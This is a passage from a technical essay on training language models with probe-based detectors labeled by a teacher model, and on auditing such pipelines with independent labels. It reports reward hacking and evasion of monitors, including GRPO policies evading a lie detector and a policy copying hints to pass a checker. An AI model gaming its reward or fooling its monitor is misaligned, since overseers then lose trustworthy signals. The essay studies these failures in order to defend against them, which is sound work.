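Four probes were trained on Gemini's labels. One finds claims in a text, and another estimates whether a claim is false. The other two, trained on 489,260 graded corrections and 138,498 graded withdrawals, supply the reward.

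The probe for false claims had an AUC of 0.94 on held-out data and was well calibrated, so about 70% of the claims it scored at 0.7 were false. Once the policy was trained and the probes had to find the claims themselves, 85% of the claims they flagged were false, but they caught only 56% of all false claims. The published counts imply that they also flagged about 2% of the claims that weren't false, which makes J about 0.54. All these figures use Gemini's verdicts as the ground truth.

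During training, the policy wrote 32 responses to each flagged claim. A probe scored each correction or withdrawal, and the original Gemma checked that each one was readable and specific.

### What the 58% reduction consists of

The complete system reduced hallucinations by 58%. Readers can use the published counts to track the number of false claims per answer through each stage.

| Stage | False claims per answer | Contribution |
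|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17.5 | |
| Trained policy on its own | 15.8 | 10 points |
| Corrections inserted while the policy writes | 9.6 | 35 points |
| After subtracting claims that the corrections resolve and adding correct claims that they spoil | 7.4 | 13 points |

A user who gets the trained policy without the probes gets only the first 10 points. The 35 points come from the effect of inserted corrections on the rest of the answer. Prasad and colleagues think the corrections teach the model to be more cautious, and the model did make fewer claims, about 59 per answer compared with 64. The 58% also depends on writing 32 versions of each correction and using the reward probes to pick one.

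The original Gemma, with the same probes and inserted corrections but no reinforcement learning, achieved a reduction of about 31%. Fine-tuning Gemma on the seed's corrections and withdrawals achieved a 39% reduction in a single run. Reinforcement learning raised the share of caught false claims that the model fixed or properly withdrew. That share rose from 17% to 52% with one response per flagged claim and nothing inserted into the answer.

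Training also made the detector's false alarms more harmful. When the probes wrongly flagged a correct claim, the original Gemma left it alone 29% to 44% of the time, but the trained policy almost never did. This is partly because a readable, specific correction received a reward of at least 0.1, however badly the probe rated it, while a response that kept the claim received nothing. The reward probes were also trained only on claims that Gemini considered unsupported, so they had no examples of needless corrections. About one flag in seven was a false alarm, and nearly all of these became errors in the policy's output.

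The ninetyfold saving excludes the cost of labeling the seed. Prasad and colleagues compare the $3,818 cost of running the probes for the first 300 steps with an estimated $344,064 for Gemini's web searches. At the same price per request, labeling the seed, which involves checking 5 million claims twice in batches of ten and grading 660,000 responses, would cost roughly $58,000. With that included, a developer who trains only one policy would save a factor of five or six, and would approach a factor of 90 only by reusing the probes many times.

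### The teacher as final grader

Gemini also graded the final result, with the same instructions and web search it had used to label the seed, so the test cannot reveal blind spots that the probes inherited from Gemini.

Suppose that each of the original model's answers also contained five false claims of a kind that Gemini accepts. Gemini would label them as supported in the seed, the probes would learn to pass them, and Gemini would pass them again in the final test. If training didn't change the number of these claims, the actual number of false claims per answer would fall from 22.5 to 12.4, or 45%. If training doubled them, the reduction would be 23%. Gemini's labels would show a 58% reduction in both cases.

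The other checks don't fill this gap. Prasad and colleagues inspected more than 500 random examples by hand, using their own web searches, but published no error rate. Gemini was also the judge in a blind comparison, where it rated the trained policy's answers about as good as the original model's, preferring them in 50.9% of pairs. Scores on standard benchmarks changed little, but those benchmarks don't measure false claims in long answers.

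A test graded by the teacher can still find errors that originate in the detector. The share of responses that Gemini graded as successful mostly rose during training. It would have stalled or fallen if the policy had learned to write corrections that fooled the probes but not Gemini. In an earlier version of the project, Prasad and colleagues used Gemma's own written verdicts as the reward, and the policy hallucinated more. Gemini's grades could reveal that failure because the faulty judge was a different model.

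### Comparing the two designs

| | Lie detector | Feature rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | 3,250 examples with known labels | About 5 million claims labeled by Gemini |
| What the detector reads | The last token of an answer | Each correction or withdrawal as a whole |
| Source of the activations | The frozen original model | The frozen original model |
| When it judges | Once, before policy training | At every step of policy training |
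| Reward for an error that passes | Higher than for the truth | No higher than for a good correction |
| Final grader | GPT-4o, which did not label the seed | Gemini, the teacher |

Both detectors read activations from a frozen copy of the original model as it processes the policy's text. The policy therefore can't lower its score by changing its own activations, but it can still try to do so by writing different text. Prasad and colleagues credit the frozen copy and the readability checks with preventing evasion. The frozen copy can't be sufficient on its own, because the GRPO policies in the lie-detector study evaded a detector that also read from one.

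The incentives are a more likely reason for the different outcomes. Cundy and Gleave deliberately rewarded an undetected lie more than the truth. In the hallucination study, a bad correction that the probe scores as good earns no more than a good one, so the policy has less to gain from finding the probe's mistakes. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that longer training might change the result. They also found that the reward probes selected equally good corrections whether they read the frozen model's activations or the trained policy's, so the probes were still usable on the policy after training.

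Neither study measures how a teacher's errors reach the policy, because one has no teacher and the other has no independent labels to compare with its teacher's. The lie-detector study also leaves out differences in quality between honest answers, because every pair contrasts a lie with the truth. In ordinary preference data, many pairs would contain two honest answers or two dishonest ones.

A later project comes closer to using a small AI-labeled seed. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to label whether responses met the criteria of a rubric, then trained a linear probe to predict those labels from the activations of a frozen model with 1.7 billion parameters. For a test on a fixed set of answers to science questions, they trained such probes on only 2,000 responses. GRPO with the probe's scores as the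 reward raised a policy's rubric score on science questions from 0.232 to 0.643. With an ordinary 8-billion-parameter judge, which writes out its verdicts, the policy reached 0.594 and judging took 10.7 times as long.

Xie and colleagues also checked the labels from the teacher, GPT-4o. In a sample of 600 judgments, people agreed with 90.9% of the labels, weighted by the importance of the criteria. The disagreements were concentrated in softer criteria such as completeness, specificity and clarity, which suggests that they were partly systematic. But the sample came from a dataset of general questions, not the science questions the policy trained on, and the check does not show whether the policy learned to exploit the teacher's errors.

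Other recent work also keeps the detector fixed. *Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards* (2026) describes a system that rewards several cooperating models using signals from a model's attention layers. Its developers froze the detector to keep the reward stable and left updating it as the policy changes to future work.

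## Repeating the cycle with a refreshed detector

A frozen detector keeps the reward stable, but it gradually becomes less suited to the answers it judges. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) explain in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that when a reward model can't represent the true preferences exactly, training makes it most accurate on the kinds of answers that are common in the seed. As the policy changes, it writes more of the answers that were rare there. Even unlimited labels on the old answers wouldn't fix this, because they would produce the reward model that is most accurate on those answers, and a different one would be more accurate on the new answers.

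### Three ways to continue

- The developer can keep the detector and accept that it fits the policy's answers less and less well.
- The detector can label the policy's new answers and then train on its own labels.
- The teacher can label some of the new answers, and the detector can train on those.

Only the last option costs more teacher judgments. Ackermann and colleagues propose another cheap option, which is to retrain the reward model on the old labels but give more weight to pairs that the current policy would be likely to write. If π₀ is the policy that wrote the pair and π is the current one, the weight is

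[ π(chosen) · π(rejected) ] / [ π₀(chosen) · π₀(rejected) ]

They compared this with a fixed reward model and one retrained on pseudolabels for the policy's new outputs. A larger reward model supplied the original labels and judged the results. The table gives the percentage of comparisons the policy won against reference answers.

| Task and policy | Fixed reward model | Retrained on pseudolabels | Retrained on reweighted old labels |
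|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9 | 57.1 | 73.6 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 80.5 | 72.8 | 89.6 |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 21.3 | 23.6 | 24.5 |
| Chat, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 66.1 | 60.8 | 69.5 |

Pseudolabels did worse than no update in three of the four cases, although the pseudolabel runs on summaries were a third shorter. Reweighting did best throughout, but the weights may not explain most of its advantage. To stop a few pairs from dominating, the researchers raised the weights to the power of 0.001, so a pair that had become a million times more likely gained less than 2% in weight. They also switched the KL penalty's reference model to the latest policy. In a single-run comparison, that change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%.

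Reweighting also can't supply labels for a kind of fault that the seed doesn't contain.

### How errors accumulate

A simple recursion describes what happens to the detector's errors over several rounds:

next round's error = ε + r × this round's error

Here ε is the error that each round adds, and r, the copied share, is the fraction of the old error that the next detector copies. If r is below 1, the error approaches ε/(1 − r). In the table, the starting error and ε are both 2%.

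| Copied share | Round 5 | Round 10 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.9% | 4.0% | 4% |
| 0.9 | 8.2% | 13.0% | 20% |
| 1 | 10.0% | 20.0% | none |
| 1.1 | 12.2% | 31.9% | none |

Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, prove a bound with the same limits. They consider a model retrained on a dataset that grows each round by m human-labeled examples and k examples the model labeled itself. If each new model is at most δ more biased than its training data, the total bias never exceeds δ(m + k)/m. With δ at 2%, the bound is 4% if the model labels half of the new examples and 20% if it labels nine tenths.

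Their experiments show that the growth in bias depends heavily on δ. In one, half of all images showed dogs. After 90 rounds in which an image classifier labeled 80% of the new examples, it predicted "dog" only 0.8 percentage points more often, and its overall accuracy had improved because the dataset had grown. In another, the images showed activities such as cooking, and about 70% of the labels were female. The first model already predicted "female" 90% of the time, so δ was about 20 points. After 16 rounds, this rose to 97% when the model labeled 80% of the new examples, and to 95% when it labeled half. Human labels for half of the new data were therefore not enough to stop a large initial bias from growing.

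The copied share can exceed 1 when a detector turns uncertain predictions into definite labels. In Taori and Hashimoto's example, two thirds of the female healthcare workers in a set of photographs are nurses and one third are doctors, and nothing in the images distinguishes them. A classifier that always picks the more likely label labels them all as nurses. Sampling each label from the predicted probabilities would avoid this, as it does for preference pairs.

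A change in the data can have the same effect. *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation* (Kumar, Ma and Liang, 2020) constructs a case in which the data shift slightly each round and a self-labeling classifier's loss doubles every two rounds until it reaches 0.5, even with unlimited unlabeled data. In policy training, the shift may be more harmful, because accepted errors can also grow within a single round.

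### Letting the detector label its own data

Self-labeling can still help when the data change slowly. Kumar and colleagues trained a classifier to recognize gender in American high school portraits from 1905 to 1935. It was 98% accurate on other portraits from those years but 75% accurate on portraits from 1969 to 1973. Retraining it on its own labels for the later portraits raised accuracy on them to 77%. Accuracy rose to 84% when they instead worked through the years in between, retraining the classifier on its own labels at each step.

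A policy also changes in small steps, so a detector might be able to follow it in this way. But unlike a policy's answers, the portraits did not change in response to the classifier's mistakes. Kumar and colleagues also show that, without regularization, a classifier can fit its own labels perfectly without changing any of its predictions. When they left regularization out, accuracy on the portraits fell back to 77%.

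In *Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs*, Huang, Fan and colleagues (2024) applied self-labeling to reward models. They trained a reward model on 15% of a preference dataset, then used it to estimate the probability that each answer in the remaining pairs was good. At first they kept pairs in which one answer's probability was above 0.55 and the other's was below 0.45. Once such pairs no longer helped much, they kept pairs whose probabilities differed by more than 0.3. After each selection, they retrained the reward model on its own labels.

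On the HH-RLHF dataset, the accuracy of a reward model based on Llama 3 8B rose from 56.9% to 68.6%, close to the 70.5% it reached with all the human labels. The average gain across the main experiments was 7.9 points. In a test that resembled the pipeline, GPT-4o rather than people labeled the initial 15%, and the final accuracy was 67.6%. The cost per example, averaged over the whole dataset, was about a fiftieth of that with a human-labeled seed.

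Huang and colleagues also offer a proof that accuracy never falls from one round to the next, provided that confident labels are right more than half the time. This condition seems too weak. If a model is right 90% of the time, retraining it on labels that are right 60% of the time could easily make it worse. Accuracy fell in the second round of one of their experiments. They also labeled a fixed dataset throughout, so the results don't show whether self-labeling can keep up with a changing policy.

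### What confidence filtering does to a blind spot

Suppose the detector in the invented example has learned the teacher's labels well. It gives answers with fault A a 95% chance of being faulty, answers with fault B a 10% chance, and good answers a 3% chance. Each estimate is below the 45% cutoff or above the 55% cutoff, so the filter keeps all 1,000 answers, each with the more likely label.

| | Teacher's wrong labels | Detector's wrong labels |
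|---|---|---|
| Fault A (180) | 9 | 0 |
| Fault B (20) | 18 | 20 |
| Good (800) | 24 | 0 |
| Total | 51 | 20 |

The copied share is 0.39 overall but 1.11 for fault B, because the teacher's only two correct labels for that fault are gone. More rounds would not restore them. *Rethinking Self-Distillation* (2024) finds that repeated rounds correct a growing range of random label errors by averaging predictions over similar examples. It also finds that mistakes remain where the wrong label is about as common as the right one. For fault B, the wrong label was nine times as common as the right one from the start.

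A stricter filter that requires 95% confidence would drop all 20 answers with fault B and keep 980 correct labels. A check of the filtered data would find no errors, but the next detector would have no examples of fault B. As in *HackTrace*, leaving these answers out is probably less harmful than including 20 wrong labels, but the detector may well still miss fault B.

After GRPO training at β = 0.2, fault B made up 1.7% of the policy's answers. Suppose the developer trains for another round, with this new policy as the reference model. A detector that still has the teacher's error rates would lower the share of fault B to 1.2%, but the self-labeled detector would leave it at 1.7%, because it passes fault B and good answers equally often. A detector that caught 60% of fault B and had the teacher's false-alarm rate would lower the share to 0.1%.

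### Going back to the teacher

New labels from the teacher keep the detector from copying its own old mistakes, but the teacher repeats its own. The new labels also carry less information as the policy improves. Of 1,000 answers from the invented policy after its first round, about 981 are good, 2 have fault A and 17 have fault B. The teacher flags about 33 of them, and 29 of those flags are false alarms, compared with 24 of 197 in the original seed. A detector trained only on the new labels would mostly learn the teacher's false alarms and would see almost no examples of fault A. If the developer combines the two seeds, 23% of the flags are false alarms.

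Experiments also favor combining old and new labels. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of training. In each round, the latest policy wrote new pairs of answers, a large reward model labeled them, and a small reward model learned from the labels. The small model worked best when it trained on the pairs from all rounds, and less well when it trained on only the newest pairs or on a constant-size sample from all rounds. The gap between the small model's scores and the large model's shrank over the rounds, but most methods gained little after the third, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth.

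Wolf and colleagues found that restarting each round from the initial policy was the most reliable choice. When they continued from the latest policy instead, it could not recover from earlier overoptimization, even with an updated reward model. Their policy had only 410 million parameters. The large reward model both labeled the data and measured success, so the experiment could not reveal any blind spot in the labels.

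### Updating the detector during training

Ye and Benton (2026) tested a similar cycle in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, using newer models and tasks without a simple correct answer. A strong language model stands in for a human expert who can judge only a few outputs. For each output it judges, the expert writes a critique and gives a score from 0 to 100. A weaker model, the proxy, learns from these judgments and supplies the rewards for training. The proxy corresponds to the detector and starts as a copy of the policy.

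In one setting, Qwen3-8B wrote short stories of about 1,000 words, with Claude Opus 4.1 as the expert. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5 read proposals for AI alignment research and planned the best first experiment for each, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the expert.

Ye and Benton first used the expert's scores directly as the reward to find out how much improvement was possible. With on the order of 100,000 expert judgments, the average score rose by 39 points for stories and 18 points for research plans. They then measured what share of this gain other methods recovered with fewer expert judgments.

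| Method | Stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy without updates | 8% | 39% |
| Proxy with updated prompts | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer expert samples | About 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Proxy with repeated fine-tuning | About 80%, with up to 20 times fewer, or 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |

The figures for the proxy without updates favor it, because the expert checked the policy regularly and Ye and Benton used the last checkpoint before the policy's score fell. They updated prompts by adding either a rubric based on the expert's critiques or complete examples of the expert's grading. For stories, updating the rubric again after the policy had changed added little. For research plans, new rubrics did no better than the original prompt.

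Fine-tuning worked much better but needed a larger seed. A small number of examples reduced the proxy's agreement with the expert at first. The smallest successful version for stories started with 3,000 expert judgments and added 1,500 at each update, every 500 training steps.

Ye and Benton also trained a proxy to predict only the expert's scores. It received as many expert judgments as the version that recovered the full gain, and each update improved its agreement with the expert, but the policy still began to overoptimize within 200 steps every time. A proxy that learned from the critiques without the scores did as well as one that learned from both. A developer might therefore get a more robust detector by asking the teacher for explanations as well as labels. But the explanations may not be the only cause, because the score-only proxy returned a number directly, while the others wrote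 out their reasoning before giving a score. A probe or small classifier cannot write out its reasoning.

The clearest evidence that detectors become outdated as the policy trains comes from an additional test in which Ye and Benton restarted the story-writing policy from the beginning with proxies from different rounds. The proxy that had seen only the initial policy's stories did not recover the full gain, while the next two proxies did. All three agreed with the expert about equally well on stories from near the start of training, and the later two agreed with the expert more only after several hundred steps. Testing the proxies only on early stories would therefore have missed the difference.

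Like Wolf and colleagues, Ye and Benton found overoptimization hard to reverse. In the experiments with updated prompts, they had the expert score 100 outputs every 50 steps and updated the proxy when the score fell. They ran each method only once or twice. As in the hallucination study, the model that taught the proxy also graded the final policy.

### Generated text and generated labels

Models can also deteriorate when they train repeatedly on generated text. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) describes how common patterns take up more of each new training set, rare ones disappear, and outputs become more alike. In theory, a language model that trains only on its own text ends up producing a single output. Keeping enough real data in each round can prevent or slow the deterioration.

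Repeated labeling differs from training each model on the previous model's text because labeling doesn't remove any text. If a model stops writing a rare kind of sentence, the next model has no examples to learn it from. But when a detector mislabels an answer that has fault B, the answer stays in the data unless a filter deletes it, so an expert can correct the label later.

But the pipeline also trains the policy on its own text, using the detector to choose which text to favor. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) analyzes a simple version of this, in which a model retrains only on its outputs that a verifier accepts. The model improves at first, but in the long run it converges on what the paper calls the verifier's "knowledge center". If the verifier is biased, more rounds of retraining move the model away from the truth.

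A loss of variety in the policy can also make the detector's mistakes harder to undo, as *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) warns. If all the policy's answers to a hard prompt now have fault B, even a corrected detector would give them all the same low score, and GRPO would learn nothing from the prompt. An earlier version of the policy may still write some good answers, so restarting from that version can be better than continuing with the latest one.

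## Auditing the pipeline with independent labels

Moya and colleagues prove that a training log isn't enough to find a detector's mistakes if the only judgments in it are the detector's own. Even with every prompt, answer and verdict, a developer can't tell whether the detector passed any wrong answers, or which ones. The developer also can't use the log to guarantee that fewer wrong answers pass without losing good ones.

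### Why the detector's own record is not enough

The proof compares worlds that differ only in which answers are actually good. The hypothetical detector passes 803 of 1,000 answers, of which 776 are good and 27 are faulty. In a second world, all 803 would be good.

1. Training starts from the same policy in both worlds and uses the same random numbers, so the policy writes the same first answer.
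2. The detector gives this answer the same verdict in both worlds, because it has no access to the truth.
3. The same verdict leads to the same update, so the two policies are still identical at the next step, and at every step after that.
4. The two logs therefore match completely, and any alarm computed from them goes off in both worlds or in neither.

Such an alarm has a detection rate equal to its false-alarm rate, so its J is 0. Logging the policy's probabilities and gradients doesn't help, because they are also the same in both worlds.

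Even a developer who knows that some passed answers are faulty can't tell from the log which ones they are. In a third possible world, the 27 answers are good and the 776 are faulty, but the log is the same. Any conclusion about whether a particular passed answer is faulty is right in one of these worlds and wrong in the other. Likewise, an update that makes the 27 answers rarer removes errors in one world and good answers in the other. A KL penalty doesn't solve this, because it limits how far the policy moves but not in which direction.

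In the third world, nearly all the passed answers are faulty. A developer would soon notice this, but only by using knowledge from outside the log. Moya and colleagues say that such knowledge can rule out some of the possible worlds, and that a monitor may still succeed in a particular case. For example, anyone who understands programming knows that emptying a test file is not an honest way to pass the tests.

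Outside knowledge can also be wrong. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) describes a correction for judges that favor long texts. The correction assumes that length is unrelated to quality. On a set of summaries where people rated longer ones higher, it made the judge worse at finding the best summaries, and the judge's score fell from 0.52 to 0.43.

### Correcting the policy with audits

Moya and colleagues then add audits, which reveal whether a passed answer is truly good. They use the audits to estimate which change to the policy's parameters would make accepted errors (bad answers that pass) more likely, and they push training in the opposite direction. By itself, this correction can also make good answers rarer, because the same parameters produce both. They therefore remove the part of the correction that would change the overall pass rate, so that any probability it takes from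 accepted errors goes to good answers. This transfer is exact only for very small steps, and accepted errors become rarer only if the correction is stronger than the detector's pull toward them.

The developer can audit a random sample of the passed answers. If each has a 25% chance of an audit, counting every error found four times makes the estimate right on average. With a lower chance, each error counts for more and the estimate is noisier.

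In a test, the researchers had the small model Qwen2-0.5B replace each of six digits with a pair of digits. The checker tested only the last of the six pairs. Every prompt included a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning, so copying the hint was enough to pass. The model first learned from a mixture of correct, copied and rejected answers, and then trained for 20 rounds.

| Training | Answers that pass | Correct answers | Audits per run |
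|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 69.5% | 30.5% | |
| GRPO | 99.4% | 2.2% | 0 |
| GRPO with correction, all passed answers audited | 98.9% | 97.2% | 293 |
| GRPO with correction, a quarter audited | 99.5% | 95.2% | 72 |

The naive correction ended up about as accurate as holding the pass rate steady, reaching 98.4% with full auditing and 96.1% with a quarter of the auditing. Holding the pass rate steady mainly made training faster. After five rounds with full auditing, 85.0% of answers were correct with a steady pass rate, compared with 65.6% with the naive correction.

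Seventy-two audits were enough partly because the error was common. Before reinforcement learning, 56% of the passed answers were already wrong. If only 2% of passed answers had fault B, 72 audits would find one or two cases on average, with a 23% chance of finding none. The audits in the experiment were also always right. The theory doesn't cover audits with systematic errors, so a teacher can't audit its own blind spot.

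### Where to spend independent labels

A developer with a few hundred expert labels can spend them at several points in the pipeline.

| Labels spent on | What they can reveal | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A random part of the seed | The teacher's error rates, and faults that its instructions leave out | Errors that the detector adds, and faults that appear later in training |
| Outputs that the detector passes | Accepted errors and how common they are | False alarms |
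| Disagreements between teacher and detector | Many errors for few labels | Errors that both make |
| Fresh outputs from the trained policy | Faults that training has spread, and changes in the detector's error rates | The step at which a fault entered |

Expert labels usually yield the most corrections per label when spent on answers where the teacher and detector disagree. In the invented example, one detector corrects its teacher on fault A and on good answers but passes all of fault B. It disagrees with the teacher on 35 of 1,000 answers, and the teacher is wrong on 33 of them. The other two are the cases of fault B that the teacher caught. An attentive expert might discover fault B from these two, but the remaining 18 cases are among the 965 answers on which the teacher and detector agree. If the teacher had caught none, the disagreements would include no cases of fault B.

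When auditing fresh outputs, the choice of prompts matters. After GRPO training at β = 0.2, the closed form for the best policy gives a pass rate of 97% on the invented model's average prompt, up from 80%, and only 1.6% of the passed answers have fault B. On the hard prompt, where the policy started with only faulty answers, the pass rate rises from 13.5% to 80%, and 99% of the passed answers have fault B. Auditors can't tell from the log that this improvement is false, but they can use it to find the prompts where the pass rate rose most. Real learning also raises pass rates, so a large rise is only a reason to audit a prompt. One or two audits on each of these prompts would expose a case like this one.

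### How many audits

If 2% of passed outputs have fault B, a random sample of n outputs contains no case with probability 0.98ⁿ. This falls below 5% at n = 149, so auditing 149 outputs gives a 95% chance of finding at least one case. A sample of that size contains about three cases on average. An expert who recognizes only 80% of cases must audit 186 outputs for the same chance.

The original teacher would be a poor auditor. It flags 10% of the answers with fault B, so it would catch only 0.2% of the passed outputs as faulty, and it would have to check 1,497 outputs for the same 95% chance of catching at least one. It would flag about 3 outputs with fault B and 44 good ones, and someone would have to find the 3 among the 47. These figures are optimistic because they assume that the teacher's errors are independent of the detector's. If the detector copied the teacher exactly, the teacher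 would flag none of the outputs that the detector passed. Repeated votes wouldn't help much either. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), using five votes instead of one raised a small model's accuracy on a judging test only from 46.3% to 48.2%.

If 300 random audits find no errors, the developer can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%, because a 1% error rate would produce no errors in 300 audits only 4.9% of the time. A single error would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

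The limit applies only to the mix of outputs the developer sampled, and only until further training changes the policy. If 5% of the prompts are about law, about 15 of the 300 audited answers concern law, and finding no errors in those 15 is compatible with an error rate of up to 18% on that topic.

### Correcting a measured fault rate

Developers often use the detector to estimate how many faults remain. The share of outputs that it flags is a mixture of caught faults and false alarms:

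flag rate = TPR × fault rate + FPR × (1 − fault rate)

Solving for the fault rate gives

fault rate = (flag rate − FPR) / J

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) also derives it. A detector with the invented teacher's error rates flags 19.7% of the original model's answers. The formula gives (0.197 − 0.03) / 0.835 = 20%, which is the true fault rate.

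The formula fails if the error rates are out of date. After GRPO training at β = 0.2, the same detector flags 3.3% of the new policy's answers. With the old error rates, the formula gives a fault rate of 0.4%, but the true rate is 1.9%. The detector's J on these answers is only 0.17.

New error rates would remove this bias, but dividing by a small J would still magnify chance variation and make the estimate imprecise. With 10,000 outputs, the 95% margin of error is about 2 percentage points, which is larger than the fault rate. With the original J of 0.835, the same variation in the flag rate would give a margin of 0.4 points. Neither margin includes the uncertainty in the error rates.

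*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the formula to estimate how many of 65,704 pairs of items from different reviewers of scientific papers were similar. On a labeled set, the AI judge correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, which gives a J of 0.84. The researchers varied these rates at random 10,000 times to include their uncertainty in the confidence intervals. The labeled set contained no pairs from two human reviewers, so the researchers had to assume that the judge's error rates were the same for such pairs.

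When a detector's error rates differ between kinds of output, a developer who can tell the kinds apart can estimate the rates for each kind separately, using a version of the method in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026).

### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced a method in 2023 that doesn't require known error rates. Prediction-powered inference takes the detector's average over many outputs and corrects it with a random sample that an expert has also labeled:

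estimated fault rate = flag rate on all outputs + (true fault rate − flag rate) on the audited sample

Suppose the detector flags 19.7% of 100,000 answers from the original model in the invented example. An expert labels a random 400 of those answers and finds 84 faulty (21.0%), while the detector flags 82 of the same 400 (20.5%). Adding the difference of 0.5 percentage points to 19.7% gives an estimated fault rate of 20.2% for all 100,000 answers.

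The expert's labels alone would have given 21.0%, with a standard error of 2.0 percentage points. Adding the detector cuts the standard error to 1.1 points, which would otherwise take about 1,250 expert labels. The error falls because the detector is usually right, so the difference between its flags and the truth varies much less than the truth does.

The correction removes any bias that is the same for every output. But a judge saves few labels when its verdicts correlate only weakly with the truth across outputs. On the new policy's answers, the detector's verdicts correlate so weakly with the truth that prediction-powered inference would need 2.3 times as many expert labels as an estimate that ignored the detector.

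Giving the detector's verdicts less weight avoids this loss. With the best weight and plenty of unlabeled outputs, the share of expert labels saved equals the squared correlation between the verdicts and the truth. That share is 71% for the original model but less than 2% for the new policy. The detector therefore saves the fewest labels when training has removed the faults it can detect.

Comparing two policies requires auditing both, because the detector may be biased toward one of them. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) tests corrections based on such audits in an extreme case, where a different AI judge scores each group.

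### Letting the reward model choose what people check

Random audits measure errors well, but they are an expensive way to correct a whole seed. In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) had people label only the comparisons that the teacher, GPT-4o, had probably judged wrongly. To find these, they trained a reward model on GPT-4o's labels for all the pairs, then ranked the pairs by how strongly the reward model agreed with those labels.

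The pipeline kept labels that the reward model strongly agreed with and, without human review, reversed those it disagreed with most strongly. People labeled the next group of pairs, where the reward model disagreed less strongly or had no clear preference. The next reward model was trained on the kept labels and several copies of each human label, and the cycle repeated up to five times.

The method raised agreement with human preferences from 74.7% to 89.6% on the HH-RLHF dataset, using 6% of the human labels needed for full annotation. On TL;DR, a dataset of summaries, agreement rose from 78.8% to 88.0% with 7% of the labels. Having humans label the same number of randomly chosen pairs gave only small gains. Without any new human labels, five rounds on HH-RLHF raised agreement only from 75.0% to 75.7%.

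The researchers used the final reward models to relabel both datasets, then trained policies on the relabeled data with DPO. Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared each policy's answers with those of the model before DPO.

| Labels used for DPO | Win rate, HH-RLHF | Win rate, TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o plus random human labels | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| RLTHF | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Human labels only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

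Policies trained on the RLTHF labels did better than those trained on human labels alone. Xu and colleagues attribute this to their filtering, which removed some of the noise in the human labels.

The method is not designed to find errors that the teacher makes confidently and the reward model has learned. It treats strong agreement between the two as a sign that the label is right, and people check less than 0.1% of the data there. In a dataset of 100,000 pairs, that is fewer than 100 checks. If 2% of the trusted labels were wrong, people would find about two errors and agree with the other 98% of the labels they checked, so the result would look like a success.

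A method that reverses labels automatically could also reverse some of the only correct labels on fault B, because the few pairs in which the teacher correctly rejected that fault may contradict what the reward model learned from the rest.

### Combining noisy labels with a few clean ones

CleanRM, which estimates separate label-error rates for each example, has a better chance of finding confident errors. Pan and colleagues reserve 5% of the training data as clean labels, which can include examples on which the teacher was confidently wrong. If 2% of 2,000 random clean labels concerned fault B, the set would contain about 40 cases. The method then chooses error rates so that the corrected noisy labels match the clean labels of similar examples.

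The better reward models also produced safer policies. After GRPO training, Qwen3-8B's safety score on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, was 66.5% with an uncorrected reward model, 74.9% with the best competing method and 79.4% with CleanRM. A language model judged the safety of the answers.

However, the guarantees for CleanRM require the miss rate and the false-alarm rate to add up to less than 1 for every example, so J must be above zero everywhere. They also require every small neighborhood of similar examples to contain both good and faulty ones. If the teacher always passes a certain fault, the miss rate for that fault is 1 and the first condition fails. If everything that resembles the fault is also faulty, the second condition fails too. The method might still improve the detector in these cases, but the guarantees no longer apply. The experiments also don't show whether the method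 would find a real teacher's blind spot, because their label errors were artificial.

A developer can use either method to correct the seed but should reserve some expert labels for randomly chosen outputs that both the teacher and the detector confidently pass. With a budget of 1,000 labels, for example, 700 could go to disagreements and 300 to randomly chosen passes.

### A checklist for the whole pipeline

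1. **Have an expert label a random part of the seed before training the detector.** This catches faults that the teacher misses or that its instructions leave out.
2. **Label a sample of what the filters discarded.** This catches filters that remove a whole family of faults or, as in *HackTrace*, label it as good without a check.
3. **Measure the detection rate separately for each known kind of fault.** This catches a blind spot that overall accuracy hides.
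4. **Label disagreements between teacher and detector.** This catches errors that the detector added and many of the teacher's inconsistent ones.
5. **Count how often each kind of fault wins when building preference pairs.** This catches a rule that teaches the policy to replace one fault with another.
6. **Audit at least 300 random outputs that the detector passes.** This catches accepted errors that teacher and detector share, if they make up more than about 1% of passes.
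7. **Repeat the audit on fresh outputs during policy training, with extra audits on prompts where the pass rate rose most.** This catches accepted errors that grow while the reward rises.
8. **Measure the detector's error rates again before using them to correct a fault rate.** This catches a fault rate that looks low only because the detector no longer recognizes the remaining faults.
9. **Add the faults found to the next seed with expert labels, and test the new detector on other audited examples.** This catches a detector that has memorized the corrections but still misses similar cases.
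10. **Use independent labels for the final evaluation, on outputs that played no part in training.** This catches errors that the policy inherited from the teacher and that the teacher would pass again as a judge.
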